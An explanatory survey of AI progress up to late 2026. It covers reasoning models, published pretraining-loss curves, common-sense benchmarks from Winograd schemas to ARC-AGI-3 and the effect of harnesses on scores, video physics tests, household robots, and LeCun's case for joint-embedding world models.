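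Most plausibly, progress came from one large change of architecture, whose benefits took years of growing compute to appear, and from steady smaller improvements, many of them in data. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that future progress may again depend on fundamentally new architectures. Their evidence is too limited to show this, because the study ends with the methods of 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning, which has driven much of the progress since.

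### Reasoning models as a candidate for a further shift

Reinforcement learning is what turns an ordinary language model into a reasoning model. Developers start with a pretrained transformer and give it problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics questions or coding tasks. The model writes out its working at length and then gives an answer. In a common version, it attempts each problem several times, and each attempt receives a reward *r* of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The weights then change according to

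*w* ← *w* + *η* (*r* − *r̄*) · ∂ log *p* / ∂*w*

where *r̄* is the average reward for that problem and *p* is the probability that the model gave to the attempt. If two of eight attempts succeed, *r̄* is 0.25. Training makes the two successful attempts more likely, each with a strength of 0.75, and the six failures less likely, each with a strength of 0.25. Nobody has to write out the correct working. Over many problems the model learns habits that lead to right answers, such as checking a result or starting again after a mistake.

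The network is still a transformer, and gradients still adjust its weights. The training signal is new at this scale, because the model learns from whether its own attempts succeed as well as from text that people wrote.

Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the move to reasoning models was worth about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. Reasoning models cost much more to run because they produce far more tokens per answer. The tenfold gain is well below the transformer's estimated gain at either 2017 or 2023 compute levels, but the estimate describes an early stage of reasoning models.

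Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of ability and tested how well each curve predicted later results. Separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models did best on three of the measures: a general index of test scores, the length of software tasks that models can complete, and an index of mathematics tests. On these, reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved about two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine learning problems with only five attempts and no outside tools allowed, showed no acceleration.

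The pattern is consistent with reinforcement learning, because programs can automatically check answers in mathematics and coding. Epoch AI warns that subjects without such checks may not have sped up as much. Several other changes came within the same few months, including models using more computing power while answering, so the jump can't be credited to reinforcement learning alone. The fourth measure also had only about a year of earlier data.

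A jump at one company can also look like an acceleration across the whole industry. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), the blogger nostalgebraist split the general index by developer and found that the 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models kept to their old trend until late 2025, when their progress also roughly doubled in speed. He suspects that both companies went through the same change about a year apart. If so, both accelerations came from the spread of a single method.

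Progress among reasoning models has come in small steps. According to Epoch AI, the record on the general index rose by about 11 points from OpenAI's o3 in April 2025 to its GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026, in seven steps of no more than three points each. In this respect, reasoning models resemble the transformer, which was also a change of method followed by steady gains as developers put more resources into it.

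### The fall in pretraining loss in 2026

Reasoning models had drawn attention away from pretraining until November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of it. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most of the field's methods only make use of intelligence that models gain by learning to predict a very large body of data. Pachocki therefore wants developers to track how well their models predict text before any reinforcement learning.

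He measures log-perplexity, which is the average loss per token. OpenAI used a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of the training data.

According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These scores mean that the typical probability the models gave the correct next token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

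Most of the recent fall in loss came within a few months. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the 13 models in the record. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. The improvement from 0.91 to 0.76 would have taken nearly seven years at the old rate but would take about one at the new rate. The ratio ranges from about four to ten depending on how the lines are fitted, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report.

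An acceleration is surprising because, under a scaling law, each tenfold increase in compute should lower the loss by less than the one before. Steady growth in compute would therefore make the curve flatten. Either OpenAI's methods or the growth rate of its training runs must have changed.

In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) offers a mundane explanation for the steep line after February, in which OpenAI was catching up with its own trend. gw points out that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied a backlog of ordinary improvements and then used computing power it already had.

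The earlier figures support part of this. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's loss hardly moved between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later, which makes any later drop look steep by comparison. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly, and METR attributes some of the difference to Anthropic's steadier progress before then, Techkoll reports.

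Some of the flat stretch might be a measurement artifact. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the published scores may not correct for this. If the new tokens are longer on average, each one is harder to predict, and the score could stay level while the model improves. OpenAI also acknowledges that its code sample is small. However, a tokenizer change in 2024 could not by itself explain a fall that began in 2026.

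### What these data reveal about an unannounced shift

Laboratories publish few details of their newest architectures, so outsiders have to infer a change of method from its effects. Pretraining loss is a poor guide to some of these changes. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general index of ability. Someone who had only the loss curve would have missed reasoning models. Continual learning happens after pretraining, so a method for it could be missed in the same way.

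Tests of ability, by contrast, can hide a jump in pretraining. Techkoll reports that the break of 2026 does not show up in the general indices from Epoch AI and METR. METR researchers think this may be because models also differ in how well they use long answers. A company can raise its scores by improving that skill without improving its pretraining. An index combines the two, so if progress in the skill slows while a new kind of pretraining brings gains, the overall trend could look ordinary.

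Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see OpenAI's losses plotted against training compute instead of dates, which would help to separate the explanations. If the 2026 models lie on the same curve as the earlier ones, OpenAI just trained them with more compute. If they lie below it by a constant factor, the cause is probably a set of ordinary improvements. A steeper curve would be more interesting, because the transformer's curve is steeper than the LSTM's. It wouldn't prove that OpenAI had a new architecture, though, since better data may also change the slope.

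Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026 leaves the same gap, because it too plots loss against time. The loss curve was published by Jared Kaplan, who proposed the 2020 scaling rule and is now Anthropic's chief science officer. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. According to Techkoll, however, he thinks loss misses much of what makes models capable, because large-scale reinforcement learning raised capabilities a great deal while barely changing the loss.

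Outsiders cannot tell from either company's curve whether the recent gains came from larger training runs, one new architecture or many small improvements to data and training. Public research suggests the small improvements, although Patel and Han's comparison covers only published recipes and stops in 2025. A laboratory that had found a successor to the transformer would have good commercial reasons to keep it secret, and its published loss curve could look much like OpenAI's.

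## Tests of common sense and what machines score on them

A language model's loss is a poor measure of its common sense, because few tokens in ordinary text depend on knowing, for example, that a large object won't fit into a small one. Researchers have instead written questions and games meant to require such knowledge. The main difficulty has been that programs keep getting the right answers without it.

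### Winograd schemas

Hector Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern proposed the best-known test of this kind in *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012). They wanted a replacement for the Turing test, which a program can do well on by joking and dodging questions. A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ in a word or two:

- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too big.
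- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too small.

"It" means the trophy in the first sentence and the suitcase in the second. The grammar is identical, so the reader has to know that a container must be larger than what goes into it. The name comes from Terry Winograd, who published a similar pair in 1972. In his pair, councillors refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" fear violence in one sentence and because "they" advocate violence in the other.

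Levesque and his co-authors also tried to exclude sentences that a program could solve from word statistics. They rejected a pair whose first sentence said that women stopped taking pills because "they were pregnant". Pills cannot be pregnant, so a program can pick "women" without following what happened.

The first contest took place in 2016, with 60 questions and a prize of $25,000. The best program got 58% right, compared with about 45% for guessing and the 90% required for the second round. Later researchers mostly used a published collection of 273 sentences. Trieu Trinh and Quoc Le of Google replaced the pronoun with each candidate in turn and chose the version that a language model gave the higher probability. A group of LSTMs reached 63.7% this way in 2018, and OpenAI's GPT-2, a transformer, reached 70.7% in 2019. Later that year RoBERTa, a version of BERT trained for longer on more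 text, reached 90.1% after fine-tuning on similar problems. People score somewhat above 90%.

*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), which Davis and Morgenstern wrote with colleagues including Vid Kocijan and Gary Marcus, accepts that machines had beaten the test but not that they now had common sense. The challenge had rested on the assumption that only a program able to reason about everyday situations could pass. The paper argues that this assumption was wrong, since the new systems passed and still made elementary mistakes elsewhere.

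Other researchers found specific faults in the test that favour the authors' reading over the view that the models had acquired some, but not all, of common sense. Paul Trichelair and colleagues found that 37 of the 273 sentences contained a helpful association after all. In one, a tree has crashed through a roof and "it" needs repairing, and people write about repairing roofs far more often than about repairing trees. The LSTMs scored 84% on these sentences and 61% on the others. Yanai Elazar and colleagues proposed in *Back to Square One* (2021) that a program should get credit only if it solves both sentences of a pair, which a guesser manages a quarter of the time. Under that rule, popular language models without special training did no better than chance.

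Leaked answers had a small effect on GPT-3's score. OpenAI found 132 of the 273 schemas in the model's training text, in a different format. GPT-3 scored close to 90% on the full collection and only 2.6 points lower on the sentences without detected overlap.

### How WinoGrande tried to remove the clues

Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI addressed the problem of clues in *WinoGrande* (2019). They paid online workers to write about 44,000 problems in the style of Winograd's and had other workers check them. They then used a program to remove problems that could be solved from clues alone.

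The program first converted every sentence into a list of numbers with RoBERTa, which the team had fine-tuned on 6,000 problems set aside from the rest. It then trained many linear classifiers, each on a random part of the collection, and tested each one on the remainder. A linear classifier only adds up weighted numbers, so it can't reason about the events a sentence describes. If most of the classifiers got a problem right, the answer could presumably be guessed from the wording, so the program deleted the problem. After several rounds, about 12,000 problems were left.

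The best system in 2019 scored 79.1% on the filtered problems, compared with 94.0% for people. In 2022 Google's ST-MoE, a large mixture-of-experts transformer, scored 96.1% after fine-tuning. GPT-4 scored 87.5% a year later with only five examples in its prompt.

The filter could remove only the clues that a simple classifier could find in RoBERTa's numbers, and a larger network might find others. Fine-tuned systems were also trained on tens of thousands of problems in exactly the format of the test, while the people had no such practice. GPT-4's score, though lower, is therefore more informative than theirs.

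Neither test can now separate people from machines, because pretraining, fine-tuning and larger models raised machines' scores on both. Anyone who said in 2016 that answering questions like the one about the trophy and the suitcase would require a new paradigm was wrong, unless the transformer counts as one.

### Questions where the obvious answer is wrong

Word associations had helped programs pass the earlier tests, so later authors wrote questions in which the association points to the wrong answer. One such question, about a car wash, became popular online in early 2026. The software company Opper AI told 53 models that the car wash was close by and asked whether to walk or drive there. Most recommended walking, even though the car has to be there to be washed.

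Tang (2026), in *BrainBench*, turned the idea into 100 questions, five in each of 20 categories. In one, a person has to return a rental car to an office across the street and wonders whether to walk or drive. In another, the internet is down, and the choice is between searching online for a fix and phoning the provider. Tang gave the questions to eight models with no further instructions, and another language model marked the answers. The table shows six of the eight.

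| Model | Correct answers | Questions correct on every attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking | 80.3% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.3% | 71% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.3% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4 with extended thinking | 74.0% | 64% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.7% | 63% |
| GPT-4o | 39.7% | 27% |

The models did worst, averaging 40%, on questions where an object has to be brought along and on questions about what a person can see from a given position. They did best, at 95%, on exponential growth, perhaps because textbooks contain many such puzzles. Tang concludes that the models have the necessary knowledge but do not use it. In the training text, walking is usually the sensible choice when a destination is near, and that pattern overrides the fact that the car has to be there too. Scores fell by only 2.6 points on average when Tang translated the questions into Chinese, so English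 phrasing was not the main cause.

Letting the models reason at length raised their scores by only about three points, and in some categories it lowered them. GPT-5.4 lost 26.7 points on questions about everyday physics, and Tang suggests that longer reasoning led the models to abandon correct first answers. This explanation rests on very little data. Tang describes ten attempts per question, but the published totals are out of 300, which means there were three. Each category therefore has 15 answers per model, and a drop of 26.7 points is a difference of four answers.

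BrainBench also has no human baseline. Tang assumes that any adult would get the questions right within seconds. Every model got the same three questions wrong on every attempt, and without data from people it's hard to know whether the models share a blind spot or the answer key is wrong.

The models Tang tested were the leading ones in early 2026, and companies have replaced them several times since. SimpleBench, a similar test with more than 200 multiple-choice questions, has a longer record of scores. In one published example, someone puts ice cubes into a hot frying pan over several minutes, and the model must say how many whole cubes are left a little later. The question includes enough figures to suggest a calculation, but the answer is none, because the cubes melt.

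| Model | SimpleBench score |
|---|---|
| o1-preview (2024) | 41.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview (November 2025) | 76.4% |
| Claude Fable (2026) | 81.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (2026) | 86.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra Pro (2026) | 86.5% |
| People | 83.7% |

The first two scores come from SimpleBench as it stood in November 2025, and the two highest from the website Tabbit. SimpleBench has since crossed out "Still Surpasses" in its subtitle about everyday human reasoning and frontier models.

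The human average is imprecise. Tabbit reports that nine people answered 25 questions each, or 225 answers in total. If we treat these as independent, the average could easily be off by five points in either direction, and the nine people were hardly a random sample. The models are about level with people, and a lead of three points means little. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*, the prompt is also worded to get the best performance out of the models, but Tang did not attempt this.

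People also missed about one question in six on SimpleBench. Someone who falls for the ice cubes question still knows that ice melts, so a wrong answer to a trick question may show only carelessness. We should allow for the same explanation when a machine gets one wrong. Trick questions also stop working once they are familiar. So many people have written about the car wash question that a correct answer from a recent model is weak evidence of anything. Questions of this kind can show very clearly that a model fails to apply what it knows, but a high score shows mainly that the model has learned to look for a catch.

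### ARC-AGI-3, a test without instructions

François Chollet, then a Google engineer, left language out of his 2019 test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. The test-taker gets a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Because every task has its own rule, memorised answers help little.

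For years, even larger language models did poorly on the test. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that models that could not reason at length still did poorly on it in March 2026, and that the first strong results came from OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3. This is some of the best evidence that reasoning models were more than a continuation of pretraining. AI systems took much less time to do well on ARC-AGI-2, a harder version from 2025. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score in the yearly competition rose from 24% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026.

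The foundation suspects practice explains some of the progress on these two tests. A developer can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the results. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3, the model's written reasoning referred to the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta. ARC uses these colours for those numbers, but the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours.

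ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small games, of which 110 are private. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours and has a handful of actions, such as pressing one of five keys or clicking on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The games rely only on what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the ideas that objects persist and collide, that things fall, that shapes can be symmetrical or lie inside one another, and that some objects pursue goals. The designers banned letters, numbers, recognisable things like keys or flowers, and conventions like green for "go".

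Reaching the end of a game is not enough for a good score. If a person needs *h* actions to complete a level and the program needs *a*, the program gets

score = (*h* / *a*)²

with a cap slightly above the human level. Here *h* comes from a middling performer among the people who completed the level. A program that finishes every level with twice as many actions scores 25%, and one that needs ten times as many on a level would get 1% for it. Later levels count for more than early ones. A total of 7.8% could therefore come from finishing everything with about 3.6 times the human number of actions, or from playing well and getting stuck early.

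The foundation says people can solve all 135 games, by which it means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. In many games, six or more did. A typical person would probably not finish all of them.

### The scores and the choice of harness

At the release in March, the best of four leading models scored 0.5%. The table shows how quickly scores changed on the semi-private games, which the foundation uses to test commercial models.

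| Model | Standard harness | Provider's adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (March 2026) | 0.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | 7.8% | |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (December 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (December 2026) | 81.2% | |
| Gemini 4 Argon (December 2026) | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and Faisal reports those that the foundation released on 4 December.

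The two columns differ in the harness, the software around the model. A language model retains nothing between requests, so before each move the harness must send it any information about the game so far. The standard harness carries forward any notes the model writes. After GPT-5.6 Sol's low score in July, OpenAI found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026), a Chinese news report, the model received its past moves and brief notes but not the plans behind them. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

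OpenAI changed both settings in its own harness, which kept the private reasoning from one move to the next and compacted old history instead of deleting it. On the public games, which are easier than the private ones, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced a sixth as much output. It also completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first, as OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) shows. The foundation's "provider adapter" for GPT-6 Astra works the same way.

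Many people compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that these scores came from different harnesses. She also notes that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to "none", compared with 62.7% in the standard harness at maximum effort. With effort set to "none", there should be little private reasoning to retain, so the fuller record of the game probably explains much of the improvement.

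But her title goes too far, because the models improved a great deal with either harness. In the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in about two months. With retained reasoning and compaction, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 38.3% on the easier games and GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9% on the harder ones.

Which of them is fairer depends on whose intelligence one wants to measure. The foundation originally wanted no special harness, because the people who design one can put their own understanding of the games into it. It had evidence of this. A harness that outside researchers had built around three of the public games raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game but left it at 0% on a further one. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that has the model write each game's rules as a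 program, test the program against what has happened so far and plan with it. It reached about 99%, but only on the public games, and the team reran any game that scored below 80 with a stronger model and kept the better result.

The provider adapter contains no such knowledge of the games. It preserves what the model has seen and thought, and a person who lost their train of thought after every move would play badly too. The adapter's score seems the better measure of what a model can do. It is less suitable for comparing companies, because each company's adapter is different. The standard harness is the same for every company, but it also rewards skill at writing notes to oneself, which may be part of why Claude Fable 5.2 leads there.

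Models from outside the large companies have also done well. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system for the foundation's yearly competition, which bars internet access and limits hardware. Using an openly available language model on a single graphics card, the system scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard. It tries a few moves at a time and keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts. Its weights do not change in response to the test games. Frieder attributes the result to many small choices in design and training. The model uses attention and mixture of experts, and one of the entries also used reinforcement learning, so a strong score on ARC-AGI-3 evidently did not require a successor to the transformer.

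### Common sense or fast learning?

ARC-AGI-3 tests only part of what people mean by common sense, because its designers deliberately left out most everyday knowledge. No game depends on knowing what keys are for or how paper differs from feathers. The games mostly measure how quickly a player can discover unfamiliar rules, an ability psychologists would call fluid intelligence. A model could score 100% and still make mistakes about everyday situations, such as advising someone who wants to wash their car to walk to the car wash.

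The results bear on the argument about world models. ARC Prize observed that GPT-6 Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules, written in a shorthand it invented, and used them to track the game and plan. On 96% of levels it needed fewer actions than the median person. This is difficult to explain as retrieval of memorised text. At least in a small world, the system learned how its surroundings respond to its actions and used that knowledge to make predictions.

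However, the small world of these games is easier to deal with than a large one. McCarthy and Hayes worried about all the things an action leaves unchanged, but a player can see what has stayed the same, because the whole grid is visible after each move and nothing happens between moves. Someone planning to drive to the airport can't see that a relative has borrowed the car. Some of the games contain hidden information, but never the open-ended kind that made McCarthy's example hard.

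The model also keeps what it learns only until the game ends, so ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test continual learning, which some people consider the more important gap.

Training on similar games could account for some of the rise. The private games differ from the public ones, and the designers checked that they also differ from each other. But a company could have a model invent thousands of small games of this type and practise on them, much as the foundation suspects happened with the earlier puzzles. Such practice would make the score a weaker measure of how well a model copes with the unfamiliar, but it would not fully explain the score, since the model still has to discover each private game's rules by playing. The foundation is developing ARC-AGI-4 for early 2027, which Faisal says will test whether systems can come up with new ideas.

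### Physical common sense in video

Stephen Cave's remark about the common sense of a mouse concerned three-dimensional objects, and word puzzles and two-dimensional games reveal little about how well a program understands those. The usual tests of physical understanding use a method from research on babies, who look longer at events that should be impossible. The researcher shows a program two nearly identical videos in which a ball rolls behind a screen. The ball comes out on the other side in the first video but vanishes in the second. The program passes if its measured surprise, usually the error in its predictions of what comes next, is higher for the second video. A program that guessed at random would score 50%.

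Quentin Garrido and colleagues at Meta used this method in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025). Their network, V-JEPA, is trained on ordinary videos with parts hidden, and it predicts learned features of the hidden parts rather than every pixel. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, has long favoured this approach over predicting text. V-JEPA scored 98% on IntPhys, a set of simple computer-generated scenes, but only 62% on a set of filmed ones. The language models the team tested, which could also process video, scored close to chance.

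A few months after V-JEPA scored 98%, some of the same researchers published IntPhys 2, which shows the same kinds of impossible event in richer scenes built in a game engine. People were almost always right, and most models were again close to 50%. If V-JEPA had learned in general that objects persist, more varied scenes should not have mattered so much, so its high score on the first set probably depended partly on how simple the scenes were.

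Video generators offer another way to test a machine's grasp of physics, because a generator has to predict what happens next. For *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (2025), Saman Motamed and colleagues filmed real events, such as one object hitting another or liquid being poured. They gave several generators the beginning of each film and compared the generated continuations with the real ones. On a scale where 100 is the agreement between two real recordings of the same event, the best generator scored below 30. How realistic a generator's videos looked had little to do with how well they followed physics.

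Scores on these tests can also be misleading. A model that receives only one or two frames per second may fail because it missed the moment when the ball vanishes, not because it lacks common sense. In the tests with paired videos, a small editing flaw could give away the impossible version, much as an association can give away the answer to a Winograd schema.

### Household robots

Robots provide the hardest test, because they must act on their predictions. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence presented π0.5, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. In homes that were absent from its training data, it put dishes in the sink and tidied bedrooms. With training data from about 100 homes, it did almost as well in a new home as a model trained in that home. Meta reported in June 2025 that a robot controlled by V-JEPA 2, the successor to V-JEPA, picked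 up and placed unfamiliar objects in unfamiliar laboratories in 65% to 80% of attempts. The model's training included less than 62 hours of robot recordings.

In both cases the type of task was familiar, though the rooms or objects were new. A robot that has learned to clear tables in 100 homes can clear one in a new home without knowing why people clear tables. Longer chores were much harder. In the BEHAVIOR challenge at the end of 2025, robots in a simulated house had to do 50 household tasks, and teams could train on 10,000 demonstrations. The winning system scored 26%, even with credit for partly finished work.

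A robot can fail at a chore for reasons unrelated to common sense, such as a clumsy gripper. The BEHAVIOR challenge partly controls for this. People recorded the demonstrations by steering the same simulated robot, so its body was capable of every task and the shortfall must lie in the software. But the score doesn't distinguish between a bad plan and a good plan carried out badly.

These results on video and robots all date from 2025, when the best models scored close to zero on games like those in ARC-AGI-3. They are better read as a minimum than as a measure of what machines could do at the end of 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) mentioned substantial progress on robotics evaluations in pre-release tests. But machines were furthest behind people on physical tasks in 2025, and a perfect score on a two-dimensional game is no evidence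 that they have caught up at them.

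## Arguments that a further shift is needed, and the replies

Machines' trouble with physical tasks has convinced some researchers that better language models will never be enough. The most prominent of them is Yann LeCun, who left Meta at the end of 2025 to found AMI (Advanced Machine Intelligence) in Paris. He told *Le Monde* that he wanted to start "the third revolution in AI", after deep learning and chatbots, according to *From language models to world models*, an article from CNIL, the French data protection authority. This is very close to saying AI needs a third big bang, although LeCun counts chatbots, not the transformer, as the second.

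### LeCun's comparison of a child with a language model

LeCun sees common sense as mostly the ability to predict what will happen in the world and how one's own actions would change it. He thinks text describes too little of the world to teach this. In *World Models* (2026), a lecture at Brown University, he asked why AI can pass the bar exam but can't clear a dinner table or learn to drive in 20 hours as a teenager can.

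He supports the argument with a comparison of data. A large language model trains on about 3 × 10¹³ tokens of roughly 3 bytes each, or 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes. Someone who read for nine hours a day would need 400,000 years to get through it. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun assumes that the two million fibres of the optic nerves each carry about one byte a second:

16,000 × 3,600 seconds × 2,000,000 bytes per second ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes

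So the child has received slightly more data through the eyes alone than the model has from all its text.

The assumed rate is reasonable. In 2006 Kristin Koch and colleagues estimated that a human eye sends the brain about ten million bits a second, or 2.5 million bytes a second for two eyes. But much of this is repetition, because both eyes receive nearly the same picture and a child's bedroom hardly changes from one second to the next. High-definition video streams at about five million bits a second, and at that rate 16,000 hours would take up only a third of LeCun's figure. Text also compresses well, to about a tenth of its size with a good language model, so neither total measures how much there is to learn. LeCun has replied that systems learn from redundancy, since nothing in purely random data can be predicted. This is a fair answer, but it means that counting bytes can't settle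 the matter.

People born blind receive almost none of this visual data, yet they grow up with ordinary common sense. They also learn about space through touch and movement, so their common sense doesn't prove that text would be enough. Colour is a better test, because people can't perceive it by touch. Judy Sein Kim and colleagues (2021) asked blind and sighted adults about unfamiliar objects on an imaginary island. Both groups expected two natural objects of the same kind to share a colour more often than two manufactured objects of the same kind. The blind participants must have learned this largely from what other people say, so language can evidently convey some understanding of things a person has never perceived.

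Models that learn from video are also a problem for the comparison. V-JEPA 2 trained on a million hours of video, over 60 times the child's waking life, but it doesn't have a four-year-old's understanding of objects. More sensory data is therefore not enough by itself. This weakens LeCun's calculation but supports his broader case, because it suggests that machines need a different way of learning from what they observe.

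### How a joint-embedding predictive architecture works

The obvious way to learn from video is to predict the next frame pixel by pixel. Suppose a white ball is equally likely to roll left or right. A given pixel on the left will then be white (1) or black (0) with equal probability. If the network predicts *p*, its average squared error is

½(1 − *p*)² + ½*p*²

which is smallest at *p* = ½. The best prediction is thus a grey smear on both sides, although no real ball ever looks like that. Newer video generators avoid the blur by picking one possible future, but they still have to work out every leaf and shadow in it.

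LeCun's alternative, the joint-embedding predictive architecture or JEPA, predicts a summary of the next frame instead. An encoder *f* turns the current frame *x*ₜ into a list of numbers. A predictor *g* takes this list and an action *a*ₜ, such as a movement of a robot's arm, and estimates the list for the next frame. The program then encodes the real next frame and measures the difference:

loss = ‖*g*(*f*(*x*ₜ), *a*ₜ) − *f*(*x*ₜ₊₁)‖²

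Training adjusts the encoder as well as the predictor, so the encoder can reduce the loss by leaving out unpredictable details, like the fluttering of leaves. But it can also reduce the loss to zero by giving every frame the same list, a failure known as collapse. Some versions prevent this by using a slowly changing copy of the encoder to produce the targets. Others add a penalty when the lists for different frames are not well spread out.

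A trained JEPA can be used to plan a robot's actions. The program encodes a picture of the goal, tries out many sequences of actions in the predictor, and selects the sequence whose final predicted list is closest to the list for the goal. The robot carries out the first action or two, and the program plans again from the new camera image. This is much faster than planning by generating video. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) reports that planning with V-JEPA 2 takes about 16 seconds per action, compared with about four minutes for a system that generates pixels.

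Errors still accumulate over long plans. LeCun gives the example of travelling from his New York office to Paris, which nobody plans as a series of muscle movements. A person first decides to go to the airport, then to take a taxi, then to go down to the street. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of this layered planning built at AMI from a stack of several JEPAs. Each level predicts twice as far ahead as the one below and sets goals for it.

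In a simulated maze, a four-legged robot reached its goal in 18% of attempts with one level and 73% with three, and planning with three took less computing. Adding a fourth level lowered the success rate to 63%. The upper levels no longer represented the robot's legs but still represented its position, which is what a planner needs in a maze. A stacked system that used the same kind of list at every level succeeded only about half as often, so both the abstraction and the subgoals helped.

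On recordings of real robots, the encoder represented the room and discarded the arm, because the unchanging background was the easiest thing to predict. Planning performance fell to zero. A JEPA learns what is predictable, which is not always what matters, so Zhang and colleagues had to fix this by also training the network to work out which action had led from one frame to the next. They have compared the resulting plans only with the paths that human operators took, and have not yet tried them on a physical robot.

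### What AMI and related groups have shown

The largest test so far did involve a physical robot. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained predictors with up to 8 billion parameters on 15,022 hours of video from 12 types of robot. That is close to the 16,000 hours that LeCun says a four-year-old has been awake, though some of the video shows the same events from several cameras. The work comes from Meta, though French Tech Journal's *AMI + JEPA* (2026) treats it as AMI's, and one of the senior researchers has since joined AMI.

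Prediction error fell smoothly as training compute grew, and a curve fitted to the smaller models accurately predicted the error of the largest. In simulation, abilities appeared in a sensible order. Models could move an arm to a target after about 10²⁰ operations, do so while holding an object after about 3 × 10²⁰, begin to get round obstacles at about 10²¹, and push an object towards a target only after about 10²². This kind of scaling made language models attractive to investors, but the fitted curve is close to its lower limit, so more compute alone won't help much.

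On the real robot, the largest model received only a picture of the finished task as its instruction. It grasped objects in 67% of attempts, lifted them in 50% and moved them to a new place in 27%. An imitation-based model, π0.5, scored 5%, 0% and 53% on the same tasks. Zholus and colleagues warn against comparing the two directly, because π0.5 received its goals in words and had extra training on data from this kind of robot. Both models are far less capable than a ten-year-old who can clear a dinner table.

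*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026), which LeCun and Randall Balestriero released in October, drew more attention. Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve*, relayed the claim that a small, well-trained model forms a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size. The paper measures a narrower property, how similarly a text network and an image network arrange matching texts and pictures. In one comparison, a text JEPA with 109 million parameters scored between 0.215 and 0.230, while the best language model, with 72 billion, scored between 0.193 and 0.210.

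However, the result depends heavily on which pieces of text the JEPA learns to relate. With badly chosen pairs it scored at most 0.116, while ordinary next-token prediction scored at least 0.137 on the same texts. The study also counts against LeCun's main argument, because the small network learned from text. If text alone can teach a network to arrange things much as vision does, text must contain a good deal of information about the physical world.

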